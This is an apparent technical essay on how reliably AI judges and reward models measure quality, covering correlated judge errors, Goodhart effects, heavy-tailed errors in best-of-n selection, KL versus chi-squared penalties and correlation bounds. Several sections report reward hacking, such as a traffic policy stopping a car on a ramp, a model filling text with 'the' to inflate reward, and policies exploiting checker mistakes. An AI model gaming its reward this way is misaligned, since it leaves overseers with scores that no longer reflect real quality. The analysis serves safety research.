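Developers often ask several AI judges and take the majority vote, hoping that their mistakes will cancel. How far this works depends on c, the correlation between two judges' errors. If all k judges have errors of equal size, averaging them multiplies the error variance by (1 + (k − 1)c)/k. Independent judges would multiply it by 1/k. The panel therefore reduces error only as much as a smaller number of independent judges would:

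effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)·c).

In the worked example, raters share 0.2 of the total error variance of 0.5, so the shared fraction, c, is 0.4. Nine raters are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, and adding more raters cannot raise that number above 1/c, or 2.5 (own calculation).

Real panels of AI judges can be about this bad. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Their errors correlated at 0.44, which made the nine judges equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. However, a developer would need correct labels to identify that judge.

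Kohli also had the judges decide, for 1,000 items, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

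Some of this correlation could arise because certain items are hard for everyone. To check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar extent. The correlation fell to 0.06 after shuffling, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation. This test does not account for items that are hard only for language models.

Ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters on the same kinds of items, about twice as many as the nine AI judges. But a majority vote of people determined the correct answer, so this comparison doesn't count errors that most people share.

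Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.56 among three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which is higher than the average across Kohli's whole panel. Each of the three was 91–93% accurate on 400 RewardBench pairs, but by the formula they are together equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5.

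A panel's effective number does not measure how often each judge is wrong, so raising it does not by itself make the panel more accurate. The ten weak judges were right only 63% of the time on average. Adding five weak judges to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective number from 1.88 to 3.83 but its majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strong judges from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves.

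Wrong labels in the benchmark may account for some or all of the 0.56 correlation. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error. If 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently misjudged about 3% of pairs, the apparent errors would correlate at about 0.59 (own calculation). Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation hardly changed. However, they report this test for the ten weak judges, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect.

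Taking more votes from the same model adds the least. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes from one Qwen3 model, so even an unlimited number of them would be worth less than 1.1 independent votes. For a MiniMax model, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71.

Correlated votes can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and tested whether the ten judges favoured the reference response significantly more often. The result was significant in 79% of draws when every vote was counted as independent evidence, but in only 52% when each pair was treated as one observation.

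### How to find shared error

More detailed statistics on annotators' labels can still miss a bias that every annotator shares. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation due to the items from variation due to the annotators, and recommends that several people judge the same items more than once. This can show which annotators are erratic or unusual, but a shared bias would still look like a property of the items.

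A developer can check for shared errors by having experts, meaning people with more time, knowledge or information than the raters, judge a small sample again. In the worked example, raters who agree on 75% of pairs should be right on 82% if they share no error, and on 75% if they do. Checking 200 pairs gives a margin of about six percentage points, just enough to tell these apart (own calculation, assuming the experts make no mistakes). Kohli's estimate of the effective number of AI judges also settled after about 200 items. The experts must work differently from the raters, though. Wen and colleagues took their correct answers from people who had read the stories without a time limit, because another person with the same three minutes as the evaluators would probably have made many of the same mistakes.

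Verifiable tasks, such as programs and mathematics problems, have answers that a computer can check, so they can show how often raters approve something wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes mistakes that the checkers themselves make, some of which a policy can learn to exploit. The larger limitation is that these tasks don't show how well raters judge answers that no program can check. A labeler who reliably spots bugs may still overrate flattery in a conversation about a wedding dress.

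Developers can test for a suspected bias by changing one feature of a response and seeing whether the preference changes. Rewriting can accidentally alter other features, so Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each changed answer again to remove the added feature, then compared the two rewritten versions. They then trained reward models on extra pairs that marked the padded, vague or flattering version as worse. This reduced how often the models went against the human majority from 39.4% of comparisons to 32.5%. This kind of test doesn't need an answer key, but it finds only the biases that someone has thought to test.

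## If errors are unrelated to true quality, can optimizing harder hurt?

Even when errors are independent of true quality, optimizing harder can hurt if a few errors are much larger than the rest. As we choose from more responses, true quality can rise and then fall, while the usual measures of reliability hardly change. If the errors are normally distributed instead, choosing from more responses always raises true quality, however unreliable the scores are.

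### With normal errors, more selection always helps

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an error that has nothing to do with that quality. The best straight-line prediction of quality from score has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent, the covariance is simply Var(quality), so the slope is the reliability:

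expected quality = average quality + reliability × (score − average score).

The line is the best straight-line predictor of quality from score whenever the error is independent of quality. Gao and colleagues prove that when quality and error are both normally distributed, the average quality of responses at each score lies exactly on the line. If quality is normally distributed and the error stays within a narrow range, the line closely approximates that average.

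Test theorists have long used the same formula to estimate a person's true score. Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, give Truman Kelley's 1947 version, a weighted average of the group mean and the observed score, with the reliability as the observed score's weight. If a student scores 20 points above average on a test with a reliability of 0.8, the estimated true score is 16 points above average. Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, warns that the seemingly innocuous assumption of a straight line conflicts with other parts of classical test theory. The assumption poses a more specific danger for best-of-n, because reliability gives the slope across ordinary responses, while best-of-1,000 depends on the slope at the highest scores, where the true relationship may no longer follow the line.

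If it hasn't bent, the gain from best-of-n is easy to calculate. Let M(n) be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The top response leads the average by M(n) standard deviations of the score. Multiplying by the reliability converts this into a lead in quality, and one standard deviation of the score equals one standard deviation of quality divided by √reliability. Therefore

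gain in true quality = √reliability × M(n) × standard deviation of quality.

M(n) is 1.77 for 16 draws, 2.43 for 80 and 3.24 for 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that it never exceeds √(2 log n) and approaches that value as n grows, so M(n) keeps rising, but slowly.

With a reliability of 0.75, best-of-16 gains 0.87 × 1.77 = 1.53 standard deviations of quality. The same gain takes 80 draws with a reliability of 0.40 and about 900,000 with a reliability of 0.10 (own calculations). Lower reliability increases the computation needed, but optimizing harder does no harm at any reliability above zero. If all errors were unrelated to true quality, there would be no minimum reliability for optimizing harder, and the only question would be whether the gain justified the computation.

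The formula uses the reliability of the score used for selection, not that of a single preference label. It also assumes that all repeatable variation in the score reflects true quality. If raters share a normally distributed bias that is unrelated to quality, validity replaces √reliability in the formula, and optimizing harder still improves quality, but more slowly. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.70 and a squared validity of 0.50, best-of-16 gains 1.25 standard deviations, not the 1.48 calculated from reliability (own calculation).

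### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors. This is the effect in the formula above.
- **Extremal:** optimization reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
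- **Causal:** acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal, because the measure was only correlated with the goal and did not produce it.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different goals manipulates the measure.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional effect with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. It calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. The correction makes expectations realistic, but it changes the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. If all scores are equally reliable, they shrink towards the average by the same proportion, and the same response still ranks first.

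Gao and colleagues apply all four effects to reward models. If a reward model has learned to favour length, the effect is extremal once responses grow longer than any the labelers saw. It is causal if longer answers were better only because they were more informative, since a policy can add words without adding information. In an adversarial effect, the policy would manipulate the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this.

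They considered extremal effects the main cause of the decline in their experiments, but noted that errors with a different distribution could also cause a decline. This could happen even if the errors were unrelated to true quality.

### Light and heavy tails

A distribution's tail describes how quickly large values become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Student's t, log-normal and power-law distributions are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

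The tail of the error distribution matters because a very high score can come from either high quality or a large error. For a given score, if quality is one point higher, the error must be one point smaller. With a standard normal error, an error of 5 is 245 times as likely as an error of 6, so high quality is a much better explanation. With a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, an error of 5 is only about twice as likely as one of 6, and an error of 50 is only 8% more likely than one of 51 (own calculations). A score that extreme contains almost no information about quality, so the best estimate of quality returns to the average.

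Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this reasoning into a theorem for cases where quality has an upper limit. Suppose half of all responses are correct, with a quality of 1, and the rest are wrong, with a quality of 0. As n grows without limit:

- With normal errors, the share of correct responses among those selected approaches 100%.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off. If their standard deviation is 0.71, it stops at 88% (own calculation from the theorem).
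- With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to 50%, as if the developer had chosen at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove similar results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for quality with no upper limit. They model optimization as keeping only the responses that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. Both results assume that the errors are independent of quality. If the tail of the errors falls faster than any exponential, the average quality of the kept responses rises without limit (Theorem 6). If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality returns to where it started (Theorem 5).

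The effect of optimizing harder depends on how the tails of quality and error compare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a case where both follow power laws. If quality has the heavier tail, the score becomes an almost perfect guide to quality among the top responses, because the most extreme scores nearly always come from exceptional quality.

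They also distinguish weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law by the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring options. In the weak form the correlation goes to zero, so further optimization is useless, and in the strong form it turns negative, so further optimization is harmful. With normal errors the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and quality still improves. With power-law errors and a limited range of quality, the correlation turns negative.

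El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from this. When score and quality correlate at 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive, and at 0.99, so can selecting more strictly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is less restrictive than it sounds because it comes from a case where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, a perfect choice of the top 14% would already average 0.93 (own calculation), so stricter selection could add little. In their example with two power laws, the harm began only at around the top one in four million.

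### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning may not protect against rare errors. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that if scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof constructs such a policy by changing the original only so that it produces responses scoring above some threshold t with probability c/t. These responses score at least t, so they raise the average by about c or more. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which these responses have become more common. For a heavy-tailed score, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks as t rises.

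Suppose the original policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. A new policy that scores above 1,000 one time in 100 raises the average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original. One that scores above a million one time in 100,000 raises the average by the same amount with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require at least 50 nats (own calculations). In the heavy-tailed case, the new policy gives the same responses as before nearly all the time, so its true quality can stay the same while its average score becomes very large.

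If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, gradually weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit (Theorem 4).

Theorem 1 proves that bad policies exist but not that training will find them. To test whether it would, Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on a reward with an added heavy-tailed error, based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. The model first wrote reasonable text with a few extra "the"s, then text that was mostly "the", while the proxy reward passed a billion.

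They note that capping the reward would have prevented this. But a cap can cause its own errors where true quality is heavy-tailed, as with a trader's profits. Squashing scores into a limited range also doesn't help best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores, so the most overrated response still comes first.

### The same reliability, different results

Reliability is a poor guide to where quality peaks, as simulations by Kwa and colleagues show. They gave quality a standard deviation of 2 and most of their error distributions a standard deviation of 1, for a reliability of 0.8 (own calculation). They tried values of n up to 65,536. With normal errors, quality rose throughout. In five of the six combinations with t-distributed or log-normal errors, quality began to fall at an n of around 100 to 1,000, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution,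 whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never helped noticeably.

Gui and colleagues varied the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95. When errors followed a t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality fell before n reached 512 at every correlation, though higher correlations delayed and softened the decline. It fell even at 0.95, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.90 and would satisfy Nunnally's minimum for important decisions about individuals. When errors were normal, quality never fell, even at a correlation of 0.5 (a reliability of only 0.25).

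In a simpler case, where half of the responses are correct, Gui and colleagues calculated the best n exactly. It was 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed the best n and mainly reduced how much selection helped.

### One large error in a thousand

Optimizing harder can lower true quality even when the error distribution isn't heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. One badly overrated response can be enough, as an example from Gao and colleagues shows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a true quality score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much higher proxy score but a true quality score of −0.34. The tornado still won at n = 1,000, but better answers won again at larger n. One riddle is also weak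 evidence.

In this example, true quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and every score has a normally distributed error with a variance of 0.25. The scorer also overrates one response in 1,000, chosen at random, by 10 points. This adds about 0.1 to the error variance, so the reliability is 1/1.35, or 0.74. To isolate the effect of these rare large errors, the table compares this scorer with one that has the same reliability but only normally distributed errors. Gains are in standard deviations of true quality (own calculations).

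| Responses drawn | Only normal errors | One response in 1,000 overrated by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.52 | 1.55 |
| 200 | 2.36 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.79 | 1.22 |
| 3,000 | 3.05 | 0.80 |

The scorer with rare large errors is slightly better at small n, because its scores for the other 999 in every 1,000 responses are more accurate. Its gain peaks at about 2.04 near n = 140. By n = 1,000, the sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated response, and an overrated response is then almost always selected. Its expected quality is average, because the scorer overrates responses regardless of quality.

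The gain falls to a low of about 0.79 near n = 2,500 and then rises again. By then the sample usually contains several overrated responses, and the scorer picks a good one among them. But the gain doesn't pass its earlier peak until n is about 55,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical calculations with log-normal errors, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 5 implies that any such recovery is temporary, because log-normal errors have no upper limit and larger ones keep appearing. The recovery in the table's example lasts only because every large error is exactly 10.

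### Why agreement doesn't reveal it

Suppose two scorers of this kind judge the same pairs, each with its own rare errors. They agree on which response is better 79.4% of the time, compared with 79.5% if neither made the rare errors. Two scorers with the same reliability of 0.74 but only normal errors would agree on 76.6% of pairs (own calculations). A developer who chose scorers by agreement rate would therefore choose the ones that fail at large n.

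If both scorers overrate the same responses, the large errors very slightly increase agreement. A-or-B comparisons also don't show the size of an error, because a response overrated by 10 points wins in the same way as one that is slightly better.

Comparing numerical scores can overstate reliability. If the two scorers rate 200 responses, there is a 67% chance that neither makes a large error (own calculation). In that case, the correlation between their scores will be close to 0.80, higher than the true reliability of 0.74.

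Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Best-of-n depends mostly on the top 1/n of scores, so an error that affects only the top 1 in 1,000 scores has little effect until n approaches 1,000. Testing up to a given n therefore can't rule out a decline at larger n.

Inspecting the top-scoring responses would reveal the fault. If a developer drew 1,000 responses for each of 20 prompts and had careful experts judge the top-scoring response to each, about 13 of the 20 would be overrated (own calculation). This takes 20,000 responses but only 20 expert judgments. It works only if the experts don't share the scorer's error.

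### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama 2 chat model were approximately normally distributed. For 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia-based model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

Since random sampling rarely finds extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02 while diverging from Llama by 13 nats. Ordinary selection could raise the score far more with the same divergence, so this is not the low-divergence exploit that Theorem 1 describes.

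This is reasonable evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but the search did not cover all possible texts. The researchers also measured the distribution of scores, not errors. An error of 10 points would stand out in a plot of 16,000 scores, but one that lifts a bad response just into the range of the best ones would not.

Tests that compare scores with correct answers are more direct. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 responses per prompt, and compared the four highest-scoring responses with the average. The top four were correct more often in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task. All six exceptions were on the coding task. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on that task peaked at best-of-2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by best-of-32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at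 best-of-32.

In these tests, ordinary accuracy was a good predictor of where limiting n would help. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the correctness of the top four responses scored 0.98 and the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without correct answers, reached only 0.36. But a set of 32 responses has only about a 3% chance of including an error that affects one response in 1,000 (own calculation), so these tests provide little evidence about such errors.

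### When errors do depend on quality

Real errors are probably not independent of quality, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If quality and error are jointly normal, average quality among responses scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (Var(quality) + Cov) / (Var(quality) + Var(error) + 2·Cov),

where Cov is the covariance between quality and error. When quality varies more than error, this is always positive, and quality rises without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, because the correlation between score and quality among the top responses still goes to zero.

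More generally, the expression has the same sign as the correlation between score and quality. If the variables are jointly normal, optimization therefore keeps helping as long as that correlation is positive on ordinary responses. The correlation can be negative even if raters agree well. For example, if quality has a variance of 1, shared error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of score goes with 0.25 points less quality on average (own calculation).

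A different kind of dependence is more dangerous. Errors may be normal for every level of quality and yet larger for some levels than for others. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, the correct ones win at small n and the wrong ones at large n. They estimate the crossover as

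n* = exp[ (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ].

The formula approximates M(n) as √(2 log n), which is too high for realistic n, so it puts the crossover too early. The table uses the exact M(n). Correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 (own calculations).

| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | Correct answer wins a random pair | Answers of each kind before the top wrong one catches up |
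|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 74% | about 2 million |
| 1.3 | 73% | about 1,400 |
| 1.5 | 71% | about 27 |

A reward model that is safe at any practical n and one that fails within a few dozen draws differ by just three percentage points in ordinary accuracy. A developer could easily miss that difference in a test with a few hundred pairs.

Gui and colleagues prove that when normally distributed errors vary in size like this, best-of-n eventually selects responses from whichever quality level has the largest errors. In their simulations with larger errors on worse responses, quality fell significantly at four of six correlations, and in one case it fell below that of random choice. One of the scorers for which quality fell still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

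Optimization can do even more harm when errors are heavy-tailed and also depend on quality. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors occur mostly on low-quality responses, and optimization drives quality towards its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet quality falls without limit because the error's tail is heaviest where quality is worst.

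Kwa and colleagues also suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Reward models appear to have light tails, and light-tailed independent errors cannot make quality fall, so they suspect that the responses with the largest errors have features people dislike. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested. Gao and colleagues think the responses had moved outside the reward model's training data. That is compatible with dependence, because a reward model that keeps rewarding length makes its largest errors on responses that are worse for being too long.

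## How strongly must the proxy correlate with true quality to guarantee improvement?

Developers rarely know whether a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed or how the errors depend on quality, but they may be able to estimate how well its scores correlate with quality on ordinary responses. That correlation alone guarantees improvement only under light optimization. If the scores are normally distributed, the correlation must exceed 0.42 to guarantee improvement for best-of-4, 0.76 for best-of-16 and 0.91 for best-of-64 (own calculations). These thresholds assume the worst possible arrangement of errors, so a reward model that falls short of them may still work well.

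### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on how people choose proxies. Someone designing a traffic controller might reward average speed because higher speeds usually go with shorter journeys. Under the definition, a score is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with true quality on the behaviour of the starting policy.

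The definition sets no limit on how wrong the score can be about behaviour the starting policy never shows. In a traffic simulator, a policy trained only to maximize average speed learned to stop a car on the on-ramp permanently. Traffic on the highway sped up, but the cars stuck behind the stopped car never arrived.

Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking has occurred when the optimized policy has lower true quality than the starting policy. This is a worse failure than overoptimization. Their guarantee likewise compares a policy with its starting point, so it doesn't establish whether the next doubling of n will help.

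### The bound and why it holds

The guarantee measures the distance between policies by χ² divergence (chi-squared). For each response, take the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and subtract 1. The χ² divergence is the average square of that number over the old policy's responses:

χ² = average of (π/π₀ − 1)².

The χ² divergence also equals the average of π/π₀ over the new policy's responses, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it is much less sensitive to responses that were extremely rare under π₀. When the policy from Kwa and colleagues' proof has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, its χ² divergence is about 100,000 (own calculation).

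Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)],

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. The new policy may only produce responses that the starting policy could also have produced.

The proof starts with the proxy score minus r times true quality, where both are standardized. Under the starting policy, this difference has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so the average difference can rise by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from r times the gain in true quality, and dividing by r gives the bound.

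Weak proxies do not benefit from the factor 1/r, even though it grows as r falls. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain can never exceed √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which shrinks towards zero as r does.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, later calculated the exact worst case over every possible true quality that has correlation r with the proxy:

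true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

This bound is tighter, but both become positive at the same correlation (own calculation):

r > √(1 − (proxy gain)²/χ²).

Below that value, some arrangement of errors with the same correlation would leave the policy worse than it started.

### Required correlations for best-of-n

Under best-of-n, a response that outscores a fraction u of the policy's responses becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the square of this ratio and subtracting 1 gives

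χ² = (n − 1)² / (2n − 1).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives this as an upper bound. Like the KL formula, it is nearly exact when the policy rarely repeats a response. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the proxy gain is M(n), the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The table combines the two (own calculations). Its last column assumes that quality and score are jointly normal.

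| n | χ² | Correlation must exceed | Reliability must exceed, if no shared error | Pairs ranked correctly at that correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 57% |
| 4 | 1.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| 8 | 3.27 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 71% |
| 16 | 7.26 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 77% |
| 32 | 15.3 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 82% |
| 64 | 31.3 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 499 | 0.989 | 0.98 | 95% |

No correlation below 1 guarantees improvement for every n. The amount by which errors could mislead selection grows with √χ², which is roughly √(n/2), while the proxy gain grows no faster than √(2 log n).

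The fourth column is the square of the required correlation, following the square-root rule from classical test theory. A typical human rater's perception has a reliability of about 0.65, and a score with that reliability would guarantee improvement up to n = 22. Shared error makes this conversion overstate the range of the guarantee. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.70 and a squared validity of 0.50, the guarantee would last until n = 28 based on reliability, but it actually ends at n = 12 (own calculations).

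The correlation also has to hold among responses to the same prompt, because best-of-n only chooses between those. If easy prompts get both better answers and higher scores, a reward model's scores could correlate well with quality across a whole dataset without distinguishing good answers from bad ones to the same prompt.

Pooling prompts can also make a good proxy look weak. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation r between 0 and 1, there are cases where a better policy exists but their bound never rises above zero. In their example for correlations up to one half, the proxy ranks the actions perfectly in the one situation where the choice matters. The overall correlation is low only because of another situation, which the policy cannot affect.

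The next table compares the improvement that a correlation of 0.9 guarantees, in standard deviations of true quality, with the expected gain if errors are independent and normal (own calculations).

| n | Guaranteed, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Guaranteed, exact worst case | Expected with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
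| 16 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.86 |
| 64 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 2.11 |

The guaranteed gain peaks at n = 8 or 9, depending on the bound, and falls to zero at about n = 57. A cautious developer who knew only that r was 0.9 would stop at around 8 samples.

### What the worst case looks like

In the worst case for best-of-64 with a correlation of 0.9, quality rises with the score until the score is about 1.6 standard deviations above average, then falls. The top 1.2% of scores belong to responses that are worse than average, and best-of-64 picks one of these 54% of the time (own calculation). A fairly ordinary flaw could produce a curve of this shape, such as a reward model that keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

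Other error patterns with the same correlation, such as normal errors that are independent of quality, do no harm at any n. The earlier scorer that overrated one response in 1,000 by 10 points falls in between. Its correlation with quality is 0.86, which guarantees improvement up to about n = 45, but its gain kept growing until about n = 140 and stayed positive after that (own calculation). A correlation below the required level therefore means only that this argument cannot rule out harm.

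For reinforcement learning, the bound is usually too weak to help. A KL divergence of d nats implies a χ² divergence of at least eᵈ − 1. The most conservative of the three summarization runs by Stiennon and colleagues ended at a KL divergence of 3.8 nats from its starting policy, so its χ² divergence was at least 44. If the proxy score had risen by two standard deviations, a guarantee of any improvement would have required a correlation above 0.95. At 9.4 nats and a rise of three standard deviations, the required correlation would have been above 0.999 (own calculations).

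A developer also has to estimate r, which requires an outside measure of quality. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of true quality, then r is at least 1 − ε. A slightly tighter version of their argument raises this bound to √(1 − ε), so an error of 19% of the variance implies a correlation of at least 0.9 (own calculation). Both bounds apply to scores on the same scale as true quality. Reward models trained on comparisons have no fixed scale, so it is simpler to have experts rate a sample of responses and correlate their ratings with the model's scores. With 200 rated responses and an observed correlation of 0.9, the true correlation probably lies between 0.87 and 0.92. The point where the guarantee ends could then be anywhere from about n = 39 to n = 82 (own calculation, assuming error-free ratings and normal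 scores).

### Penalizing χ² in place of KL

Even when the bound doesn't guarantee improvement, it suggests penalizing √χ² in RLHF training instead of the usual KL. The weaker the correlation, the stronger the penalty should be.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested χ² penalties in four realistic settings. In the chatbot setting, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and used the score of an 8-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. The other three settings were simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing. The table gives the median true quality over five training runs for the best strength and variant of each penalty. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

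| Setting | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |

Using a penalty at all mattered far more than which penalty was used. The χ² penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty in three of the four settings, and clearly better in a toy task about watering tomatoes. For chatbot responses, its lead was 0.13, while KL's results had a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs.

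The χ² penalty also works across a wider range of strengths than the KL penalty, which is better evidence in its favour. For chatbot responses, training with the χ² penalty improved on the starting policy at five consecutive strengths spanning a hundredfold range, while training with the KL penalty did so at only two. When GPT-4o-mini compared responses from the trained and starting policies, all five χ² runs won between 52% and 54% of the time, while one of the five KL runs won only 12% of the time.

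The researchers chose the best penalty strengths by looking at true quality, which developers normally cannot do. Liu, Sun and Zheng avoid this by training directly against their worst case and choosing the setting with the best worst-case result. For the same chatbot task, that setting was an assumed correlation of 0.4. They acknowledge there is still no principled way to choose this number.

When a system acts over many steps, small changes in its individual actions can add up to large changes in the situations it reaches. For example, an insulin controller that gives slightly less insulin each time can take a patient far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on changes in individual actions alone can guarantee improvement. Their guarantee requires penalizing changes in the situations the policy reaches as well. The two penalties are the same for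 a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Choosing less greedily

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close best-of-n can get to a given high-quality policy when the reward model is imperfect. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses, and let C be 1 plus the χ² divergence of the high-quality policy from the starting policy. C is large when the starting policy rarely produces the responses that the better policy favours. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of that policy by at most about

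C/n + √n·ε.

The first term reflects the risk that none of the n responses is good, and it shrinks as n grows. The second reflects the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases these errors do cause a shortfall that doubles when n quadruples. The best n balances the two terms. If the reward model's error falls to an eighth, the best n quadruples and the shortfall falls to a quarter (own calculation). The best possible method would reduce the shortfall to an eighth.

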